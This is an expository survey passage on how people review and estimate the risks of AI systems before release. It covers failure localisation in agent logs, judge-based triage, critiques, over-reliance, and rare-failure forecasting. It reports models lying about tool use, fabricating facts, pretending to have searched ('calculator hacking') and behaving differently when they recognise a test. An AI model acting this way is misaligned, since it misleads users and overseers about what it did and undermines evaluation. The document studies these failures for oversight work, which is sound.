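The annotation instructions describe a method that reviewers could use without the tool. The annotator works backwards from the final answer through the claims and sources behind it, then reads forwards to find the first decision that committed the agent to the wrong path. An unhelpful search counts as such a decision only if the agent later built on it. When several neighbouring steps are equally defensible choices, the annotator marks them all as acceptable answers. These spans averaged 4.3 messages.

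The annotators also discarded 431 (26%) of the 1,674 runs that an automatic grader had marked as wrong, either because the runs should not have counted or because the annotators could not analyse them. In some, the grader had rejected an acceptable answer over a unit or an alias. Others had an ambiguous question, an incomplete record, or several independent errors with no single critical one. The grader's errors and the ambiguous questions are similar to the invalid tests that reviewers of short cases have to reject.

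Pre-screening plausibly made this work practical, but Liang and colleagues report neither the time it saved nor a comparison with annotators who read without it. Its effect on accuracy is even less clear. Only one annotator labelled each record, so there is no measure of agreement. If the model marks a late passage that contains a real mistake, the annotator may confirm that mistake and never look for the earlier decision that caused it.

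Tests on the finished collection suggest how often a model marks the wrong step. GPT-5.5, reading each record once without the correct answer, chose the annotators' exact step in 38% of cases and a step within the acceptable span in 52%. The SearchAuditor program has the model read each record once without restrictions, once to trace unmet requirements back to their origin, and once to work through the decisions in order. A further call compares the three reports with the original messages. SearchAuditor raised the figures to 45% and 59%, so a reviewer who read only the passage it marked would look in the wrong place in about two records out of five. Claude Opus 4.6 may have done better when it pre-screened the records because it had the correct answer, which reviewers of a new product often won't have.

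Claude Opus 4.6 helped shape the labels behind these scores, but another experiment did not rely on them. Liang and colleagues took failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 on a different set of questions and resumed each one from the step SearchAuditor had identified, giving the model SearchAuditor's advice on what to do differently. This fixed 17.4% of the failures, compared with 9.4% for starting over and 5.6% for resuming at the same step with a generic reminder to think carefully. The diagnoses therefore contain useful information, though the experiment did not test whether they help a person judge the agent.

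Other tools search many records at once. Docent, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, lets a reviewer describe a behaviour in ordinary language. A language model then looks for that behaviour across a collection of agent records and groups similar results. This is useful for finding faults that recur over thousands of runs. However, the reviewer still has to think of the behaviour to search for, and will miss any instance that the model doesn't recognise.

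### Where a reader places the decisive error

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to check a reader's judgment without asking another reader. They used coding agents, whose work a program can test automatically. They restarted the agent many times from different points in a failed run and counted how often it went on to succeed. If h_t is the history of the run up to step t, then

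V(h_t) = the probability of success when the agent continues from h_t

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

Δ_t is the fall in the chance of success at step t, and the *decisive step* is the one with the largest fall. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before a certain step and in none of 32 from just after it. At that step the agent had only searched for a file, but the search led it to focus on the wrong part of the program. The *point of no return* is the step from which Shen and colleagues could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%.

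One person with a background in software engineering labelled 40 records without knowing how the runs had ended. Ten of the runs had succeeded and 30 had failed. This is where the annotator placed the first mistake in the failed runs:

| Position of the annotator's label | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive fall | 3 |
| At the decisive fall | 2 |
| After it, but no later than the point of no return | 8 |
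| After the point of no return | 10 |
| No mistake found | 7 |

Of the 23 steps the annotator marked, 18 came after the decisive fall in the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues tested ten of the marked steps directly, and at five of them the chance of success did not fall at all. Language models show a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues say this is because a reader looks for visible evidence, which appears only when the agent acts on a wrong idea, and by then the agent has often held the idea for some time. In the main agent's 47 failed runs, the agent was reading something at 81% of the decisive steps, and the typical decisive step came 28% of the way through the run.

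Only one person labeled the runs, so we don't know how much another person's labels would differ. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, gave the same answer as the annotator in 15 of the 30 failed runs. The decisive step is also an uncertain standard for checking labels. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it recovered the exact step in only 28% of trials. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success fell over several steps, so blaming a single step makes little sense. Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more reliable, and the annotator marked a step after it in ten runs.

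Annotators of the search records placed 46% of critical errors in the final third of the run. Search agents may fail later than coding agents, or these annotators may also have marked errors late. Researchers would need to restart the search runs from each step to find out.

A reviewer deciding on a release often wants to know instead whether the agent did anything unacceptable. An agent may delete a customer's files without permission and still be just as likely to complete its task. For such a reviewer, the seven failed runs in which the annotator found no mistake may matter more than the late labels. Software tests had already exposed these failures, but on a task without such tests, all seven runs might have passed the review. Seven out of 30 is 23%, though with so few records the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 41%.

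The same study gives a rough idea of how much reading a model could save by picking out the records that contain a mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol reported one in 46 of the 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful ones. GPT-5.5 did so in 36 and 4, and OpenAI's older o3 in 34 and 3. Suppose that a team has 1,000 records, of which 50 are failures, and people read only those in which the model reports a mistake:

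| Screening model | Records to read | Failures among them | Failures nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 809 | 49 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 418 | 38 | 12 |
| o3 | 321 | 36 | 14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol would save the team less than a fifth of the reading. o3 would save about two-thirds, but the team would miss 14 of the 50 failures. Ten successful runs are too few for precise estimates, and some of the reported mistakes may be real ones that the agent recovered from. A team could still make this calculation with its own records before deciding how much reading to skip.

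### Letting an automatic judge choose the cases

In *triage*, an automatic judge scores every case and people see only some of them. The earlier tools that sort short test cases by failure score work similarly, but a long answer needs a judge to produce the score. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes a triage scheme called PSA-Eval, which Meng tried in April 2026 on a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution.

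The pilot had 27 questions, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, which gave 81 answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions, such as factual accuracy and impartiality, for a maximum of 24. It also gave each answer a risk label. An answer becomes a candidate for human review if it scores below 20 or has a label other than "excellent". If the scores for the three language versions of a question differ by 3 points or more, all three answers also become candidates.

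The average score was 23.15, and the judge labelled 80 of the 81 answers "excellent", including answers that scored 15, 17 and 19. If people had read only the answers without that label, they would have read one, which was not among the two worst. Adding the rule about low scores raises the number to four. Comparing the languages selects five questions, and the combined rules select 16 answers, about a fifth of the total.

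Comparing answers across languages does not flag a question when all its versions are mediocre, just as SynthEval misses an error that two models share. One Mandarin answer scored 19, but its question was not among the five with large differences, so the Cantonese and English versions must have scored 20 or 21. The judge also gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency between languages, although it scored each answer without seeing the other two versions.

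Meng has not yet systematically measured how often the judge agrees with human reviewers, or whether the repairs that follow a review reduce failures. The pilot therefore can't show how many of the 65 answers that the rules would leave unread are failures. Meng presents the scheme as a way to decide what people should look at and leaves the final decision on high-risk answers to them, but they can't correct the judge on answers they don't see.

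Chang and colleagues' work suggests how large this gap might be. They compared several automatic judges with the majority view of their three trained annotators. GPT-5 came closest, agreeing on 83% of the procedures, which is nearly as high as each annotator's agreement with the others (about 85% to 88%). If used for triage, however, it would have passed 16% of the procedures that the majority considered flawed. In early experiments, rewriting a procedure in more words could also raise a judge's score, although the researchers had tried not to add information. Polished writing can therefore mislead an automatic judge as well as a person, and triage may filter out the cases in which reviewers most need help.

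### Written critiques

A critique is a written argument that an answer is flawed. It gives the reviewer a specific claim to check, which is usually quicker than searching the whole text. In 2022 Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model to criticise summaries that answered questions about a passage. People looking for flaws in the summaries found about 50% more when they could read the model's critiques. The critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

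McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

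Both results come from models that OpenAI has since replaced, and they are mainly evidence that critiques help reviewers find more flaws. A release decision also depends on recognising good answers. A reviewer who reads a persuasive criticism of every answer may start to reject good ones, which would not show up in a count of the flaws found.

### When the help is wrong

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) questions whether a human check is enough to make a model's annotations reliable, and raises the possibility that workers who receive suggestions produce more but understand less. Researchers call the underlying problem *over-reliance*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Over-reliance on language models is hard to measure because their outputs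 can be partly right or a matter of opinion.

To detect it, researchers need to know when the help was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes studies of people rating answers with a fact-checking assistant. It reports their accuracy on the cases where the assistant's confidence was at most 62%, which are the ones a team would be likely to pass to people. The best results came from showing raters the evidence the assistant had found, together with its search results but without its overall judgment:

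| Raters | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| With its evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The 8-point gain was statistically significant, but the difference when the assistant was wrong was not, so the evidence helped without detectable harm. No other display did this. Some helped people when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong, leaving overall accuracy no higher than before.

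Whether such a display is worth using depends on how often the assistant is right. If it raises accuracy by g points when the assistant is right, lowers it by h points when the assistant is wrong, and the assistant is right in a share a of cases, the overall change is

a · g − (1 − a) · h

This is positive only if a is greater than h / (g + h). With a gain of 12 points and a loss of 18, for example, the assistant must be right in more than 60% of cases. An assistant may meet that standard across all cases but miss it on the difficult ones that reach a reviewer. A team should therefore test an aid on the cases that people will review.

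A later experiment, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), used 122 items on which the model had low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers. Compared with unaided participants, they were 17.4 percentage points more accurate when the model was right and 5.3 points more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Other participants answered smaller questions that made up the task, without seeing the model's answers. The paper describes this method as less likely to cause over-reliance, but on the items the model got right, these participants scored 25.1 points lower than those who saw the two answers, and about 8 points lower than unaided participants.

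When the model was wrong, participants who saw its outputs chose its wrong answer more than half the time. This does not show that the outputs caused the mistakes, because the items were difficult and unaided people may often have chosen the same wrong answers. There is no sign in the accuracy figures that seeing the two answers made people worse on these items. A clearer test would compare how often people choose the model's wrong answer with and without seeing it.

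In both experiments the researchers could mark each response as right or wrong, and the published comparisons cover accuracy rather than time saved. Neither experiment involved reading an agent's record. The nearest equivalent to showing only the evidence would be giving the reviewer the relevant passages without the model's explanation or its name for the error. Liang and colleagues' annotators saw the explanation and the name, so their pre-screening was closer to the displays that reveal a judgment. A team could try each version on records with known failures, including some in which the model has marked the wrong passage.

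## From reviewers' ratings to an estimate of risk

After reviewers have rated their cases, a team still has to turn the ratings into an estimate of deployment risk. The team can learn a lot from the ratings about how bad the failures are, but much less about how often they will occur, because a tool has usually chosen the cases.

### SparCAssist's risk score

SparCAssist turns each annotator's faithfulness ratings, where 5 means that the prediction fully matched expectations, into a single number. Zhang and colleagues subtract each rating from 5 and take the mean:

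risk = Σ (5 − f) / n

Here f is the rating of one counterfactual and n is the number of counterfactuals the annotator rated. The score is 0 if every prediction received the top rating and 4 if every prediction received the lowest. For example, ratings of 5, 1, 2 and 4 become 0, 4, 3 and 1, which average 2.0.

The tool then averages the annotators' scores, weighting each by the number of counterfactuals behind it. If a second annotator rated six cases and had a score of 1.0, the total is

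(4 × 2.0 + 6 × 1.0) / 10 = 1.4

Averaging gives every rating equal influence, so one strict annotator who works quickly can make a model look riskier. The average also hides how the ratings are spread. Ten 3s give a score of 2.0, and so do five 1s and five 5s, although a model that is plainly wrong half the time is probably more worrying than one whose predictions are all debatable.

A bigger problem is that the score doesn't measure risk as Zhang and colleagues define it. They define *local risk* as the share of the volume of a region of similar sentences around an input in which the model's decision differs from an expert's. A tool could estimate this share by sampling edits evenly from the whole region and counting the wrong predictions. They consider such sampling difficult because sentences change by whole words rather than gradually. They therefore use only edits that flip the prediction,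 since these lie just across the model's decision boundary and are the most likely to expose mistakes.

As a result, the score can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose that a review has 1,000 possible small edits, that annotators give each correct flip a 5 and each wrong one a 1, and that neither model makes mistakes on the other edits:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that flip the prediction | 10 | 200 |
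| Wrong flips | 5 | 60 |
| Local risk as defined | 0.5% | 6% |
| SparCAssist's score | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Model B is wrong on twelve times as many edits but gets the better score, because a larger share of its flips are correct. The score measures the share of flips that are mistakes, not how often the model flips.

The printed formula does not use plausibility ratings. If the case rated 1 in the first example was "I seventh this movie", it should not count against the model, and leaving it out would lower that annotator's score from 2.0 to 1.3. Annotators may skip implausible sentences in practice, but a written rule to exclude them would be safer.

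Zhang and colleagues do not specify how many cases to rate. Four ratings are far too few, since the 95% confidence interval around the 2.0 in the example covers the entire scale. If ratings generally vary as much as those four, a team would need about 50 to know the average to within half a point and about 320 to know it to within 0.2. Even then, the score would describe only the cases around one review. Zhang and colleagues chose this local measure because the risk over all possible inputs is usually intractable, and they give no method for combining the scores of different reviews.

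### Grading how serious a failure is

A developer also can't decide from a score of 1.4 whether to release the model, because the score comes with no threshold. CheckList's five-point scale is cruder but refers directly to that decision. A grade of 1 means no bug, 2 a minor bug, 3 a bug worth investigating and fixing, 4 a bug that casts doubt on the model's fitness for production, and 5 a bug that rules it out. Each grade applies to a whole test, such as a set of sentences with negations, and Ribeiro and colleagues added up each participant's grades of 2 or more. The average total was 10.8 for people without guidance, 21.7 for those with the list of capabilities and 23.7 for those who also had templates. These totals are useful for comparing testing methods but a poor basis for a release decision, because five minor bugs add up to 10, the same as two bugs graded 5. A developer would do better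 to look at the highest grade and the number of bugs at each grade.

People might exaggerate the importance of bugs they found themselves, so it is reassuring that the person who regraded the bugs reached similar totals. But totals can match even when the individual grades don't. If one person grades two bugs 5 and 3 and another grades them 3 and 5, their totals are the same, but they disagree about which bug should stop the release.

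### Average-case and worst-case tests

A severity grade doesn't show how often a failure happens, and there are two different ways to account for frequency. Tan and colleagues distinguish *average-case tests*, which estimate how well a system will do on average under some kind of variation, from *worst-case tests*, which estimate how badly it can do.

In both average-case and worst-case tests, the tester chooses a kind of variation, such as spelling, produces several variants of each input, and runs the system on all of them. An average-case test records the mean score over each input's variants, while a worst-case test records only the lowest. The final result of either test is the average of these scores over all the inputs.

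Suppose the complaint classifier receives three messages in five spellings each. It gets all five spellings of the first message right, and four of the five for each of the other two. Its average-case accuracy is 13 out of 15, or 87%. Its worst-case accuracy is 33%, because it gets only one of the three messages right in every spelling.

The 87% figure predicts performance in use only if the five spellings are as common among customers as they are in the test. Tan and colleagues therefore stress that average-case tests need data reflecting real use. For a worst-case test, the tester only has to know which variants are possible, so a team with no customers yet can run one. It is also the more relevant test when a single failure would be very harmful or when users will deliberately look for weaknesses.

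Tan and colleagues describe the worst-case result as a lower bound on performance, but this holds only if the search finds the worst variant. Suppose each variant has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A tester who tries 10 variants per message will find a failure for about 10% of messages, and one who tries 100 will find one for about 63%. Worst-case results for two models are therefore comparable only if the tester searched equally hard for both.

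Tan and colleagues recommend expressing the pass mark for a worst-case test as the gap between average-case and worst-case performance. SparCAssist's score mixes the two, because the tool searches for failures as a worst-case test does, but then averages the ratings as if the cases were typical.

### Why found failures are not a rate

The same problem affects any tool that searches for failures, including AdaTest. Fifty failures might come from a model that fails on one query in ten, or from a much better model and a longer search. To estimate how often a model fails, a team needs to test it on cases drawn at random from the kind of use the team expects.

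Random cases have the opposite weakness, because they rarely include rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 queries, the chance that 1,000 random tests contain no failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The review will therefore miss the problem about 90% of the time. The number of failures to expect in use, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out, is

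E[failures] = Q × p

where Q is the number of queries and p is the probability of failure on each. With a million queries, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures.

Which model looks riskier also depends on what counts as a failure. In that paper's tests with 90 prompts, the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while another model, Gemma, produced almost none. But Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases, substantially more often than GPT-OSS. Multiplying either percentage by the number of live queries would give a sensible estimate of failures only if those queries resembled the 90 prompts.

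A review that finds no failures still gives some information. If 300 random cases contain none, the highest failure rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, or about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of cases:

| Random cases, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Reading time at 13 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 65 hours |
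| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 650 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,500 hours |

Thirteen minutes is the upper end of the time Chang and colleagues' annotators spent on a short set of instructions. The bounds in the table hold only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the bound for 300 cases rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

People therefore can't establish very low error rates by reading alone. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates such rates for school mathematics problems, which software can mark. For models that made no mistakes in a million attempts at a type of problem, it gives an upper bound on the error rate of 5.3 in a million. The rule of thumb would give 3 in a million, and the higher figure matches a 99% confidence interval. On one type of problem, the paper estimates error rates of 0.0254% for a version of GPT-OSS and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.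 A reviewer who read 300 answers from each would most likely see no mistakes and conclude that the models were equally good.

*Importance sampling* is a compromise between searching and random sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original was a thousandth as likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000. Reviewers would have 200 failures to examine, whereas 1,000 answers from the original model would probably have contained none.

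The correction works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests this with programming tasks and 1,024 labelled outputs. When the sampled failures included few of those the original model produced, the reweighted estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it if one rare failure appeared. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample without altering the model, repeatedly shifting sampling effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

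### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query can be dangerous even if the model answered it safely during the test, because most language models choose their words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test set. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the riskiest queries in the test to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

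First they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For the highest scores, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) suggests a nearly straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the riskiest should have a score that about one query in n exceeds, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score:

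Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n)))

Q_p(n) is the forecast probability for the riskiest of n queries. The paper prints the first of these two formulas with −b instead of +b, but the minus sign does not follow from the line above the formula.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose a test puts the riskiest query in 100 at one chance in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 at one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third at each step:

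| Number of queries | Chance of failure for the riskiest query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

With the sign as printed, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 99%, so the error is probably only in the text.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and the target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to produce a harmful answer. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been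 off by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms or lead reviewers to look in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues' method produced underestimates in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

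The total risk depends on all the queries, not only the riskiest one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the riskiest query. Their forecasts of the combined risk from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20.

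Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating answers. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each query and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would draw a harmful answer more than half the time. But the keyword test is rough, since a refusal that contains the keyword would also count as harmful.

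Human reviewers are useful here because the forecast depends on only ten queries. Even if the whole test produced a million answers, reviewers can read a sample of the answers to each of those ten and check that the program is counting real failures. They also have to judge whether the test queries resemble what users will send. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and users' queries come from the same source, and tested only the effect of changing the number of queries. They point out that real attackers may adapt to the model.

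### Replaying past conversations with the new model

A company that already has a model in use can take its test cases from there. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, along with everything that came before them.
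2. Discard the current model's answer and have the new model write one.
3. Run an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grading model label every answer for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers with a label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, programmers using the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

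OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Four of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 show the range, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| | Rate for previous model | Forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
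| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The one for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, was 21 times too low. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

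In the test that Williams and colleagues registered in advance, the forecasts did not beat that assumption over all 20 categories. They did better on harmful-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13 (54%). This is the strongest result in the paper, but a team can't know before release which rates will change by that much. Williams and colleagues also registered only the first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. They registered a revised set after it, but before they looked at the outcomes.

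To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and the messages were the same, so any difference from its real answers had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to run the model, which they have since corrected.

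Replayed conversations also reduce a problem with tests that people write, which is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in use. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of records from conventional evaluations.

Tool use is harder to replay. An agent may read files, call other programs and change things as it works, and the files may no longer exist in the same form. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. This model could see the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network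 services. A third model then compared a real record with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is encouraging, but the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4 and may share blind spots. Rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real work were also similar, though GPT-5.4 was replaying its own work in that comparison. The comparison tests how realistic the tools are and does not show that the method can forecast a new agent's behaviour.

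Outside reviewers rarely have access to recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents than in the others. This is not surprising, because WildChat contains mostly short chats.

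Even a very large replay can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its version to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red teaming, where people can look for a disastrous failure directly.

People also have to check the grading model. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a forecast can match the later rate even if the graders are wrong in the same way both times. Earlier work had validated the graders, but a new model may fail in ways they don't detect. Suppose a grader flags 35 of 100,000 answers. A reviewer can read all 35 in a day and remove the false alarms. Missed failures are much harder to find. If the reviewer reads 300 of the unflagged answers and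 finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of all the unflagged answers, or about 1,000, could still be failures.

Reviewers must also decide how much each kind of failure matters. After release, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Ranking problems by frequency alone would put extremist content near the bottom, but a reviewer using CheckList's scale might give it a 5.

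## Whether assisted review finds failures that held-out accuracy misses

A team with labelled data can compute held-out accuracy in minutes, while a review can take days. Assisted review is worth that time only if it turns up problems that the accuracy figure does not show. Its supporters make three claims:

- Targeted tests expose faults in models with high held-out accuracy.
- The tools expose faults that a careful team has missed with its usual methods.
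- Reviewers can judge which of two models will do worse in use.

If a model mislabels a few hundred simple sentences, it has a fault. It takes separate evidence to show that its developers would otherwise have overlooked the fault, and further evidence to show that a reviewer who knows about it will pick the better model.

### Faults in models with high accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT got 92.7% of held-out sentences right and RoBERTa 94.8%. Breaking these results down would have raised no alarm about negation. About 18% of the sentences contained one, and on those the models still scored 91.5% and 93.9%. CheckList's negation tests gave these failure rates:

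| Example of a test case | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 98.4% | 95.4% |

The last row should not count against the models, because the expected answer is "neutral" and they were trained only on sentences labelled positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues treated a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one-third and two-thirds, and a model trained to choose between two labels rarely gives a probability in that range. The same applies to plain statements such as "The company is Australian", on which BERT failed 94.6% of the time and RoBERTa 81.8%.

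The remaining rows are strong evidence against BERT. It mislabelled 8.5% of the held-out sentences with a negation, but 74% and 85% of the cases in two tests. The evidence against RoBERTa is weaker than the paper suggests. On two tests it failed 2.6% and 7.2% of cases, which is close to its 6.1% error rate on held-out sentences with a negation. It did much worse when neutral words separated the negation from the word it applied to. It also failed 54.8% of cases such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." Customers probably write such sentences less often than "The food is not poor", which RoBERTa usually got right. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates, so the published results are not a fair sample of everything they tried.

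BERT could do well on held-out sentences with a negation because a model can label many of them correctly without understanding the negation. For example, a model can label "This dull film isn't worth your time" as negative from the word "dull" alone. In CheckList's sentences, the right label depends on the negation.

The models that judged whether two Quora questions were duplicates showed similar gaps. Their held-out accuracy, 91.1% for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa, was higher than people's. But on one template, where the two questions differed only in "before" and "after", as in questions about eating before or after 10pm, BERT called them duplicates in 98.0% of cases and RoBERTa in 34.4%. On a second template, about someone's life before and after taking a job, BERT failed every case and RoBERTa failed none. RoBERTa's failure rate on the same distinction therefore depended heavily on the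 template.

Some faults show up only when a tester compares two versions of the same sentence. A large BERT model that answers questions about a passage had an F1 score of 93.2 out of 100 on its benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues gave it passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary", it wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. For each job, only the order of the names changed, so unnatural wording can't explain the differences.

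Ribeiro and Lundberg provide another kind of evidence. They retrained a larger version of RoBERTa on failures from six topics in the Quora task. One retrained model learned from 50 of CheckList's template sentences per topic. For the other, they used AdaTest to find failures, retrained the model, and searched again until new failures became hard to find. This took about three rounds and 42 tests per topic. They then measured accuracy on held-out Quora questions and on PAWS, a set of deliberately difficult pairs from outside the training data:

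| Model | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 91.9% | 44.4% |
| Retrained with CheckList's cases | 91.0% | 32.9% |
| Retrained with AdaTest's cases | 91.1% | 53.8% |

The two retrained models were almost equally accurate on held-out data but almost 21 points apart on PAWS. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have kept the original model. Even the best of the three models did only slightly better than a coin toss on PAWS. The differences on PAWS don't show how much users would notice, because PAWS isn't a sample of what they ask. The result for the sentiment model was similar but smaller. Retraining it with AdaTest raised its accuracy on a harder dataset from 62.0% to 67.0%, while its held-out accuracy went from 76.8% to 75.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

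The poor result with CheckList's cases shows how a quick repair can introduce new faults. One topic contained pairs of questions with the same meaning, such as "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" After training on such pairs, the model also treated questions about becoming "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. The topic's own tests could not catch this mistake, but another round of AdaTest did. A reviewer who only repeats the old tests after a repair may therefore approve a model with new faults.

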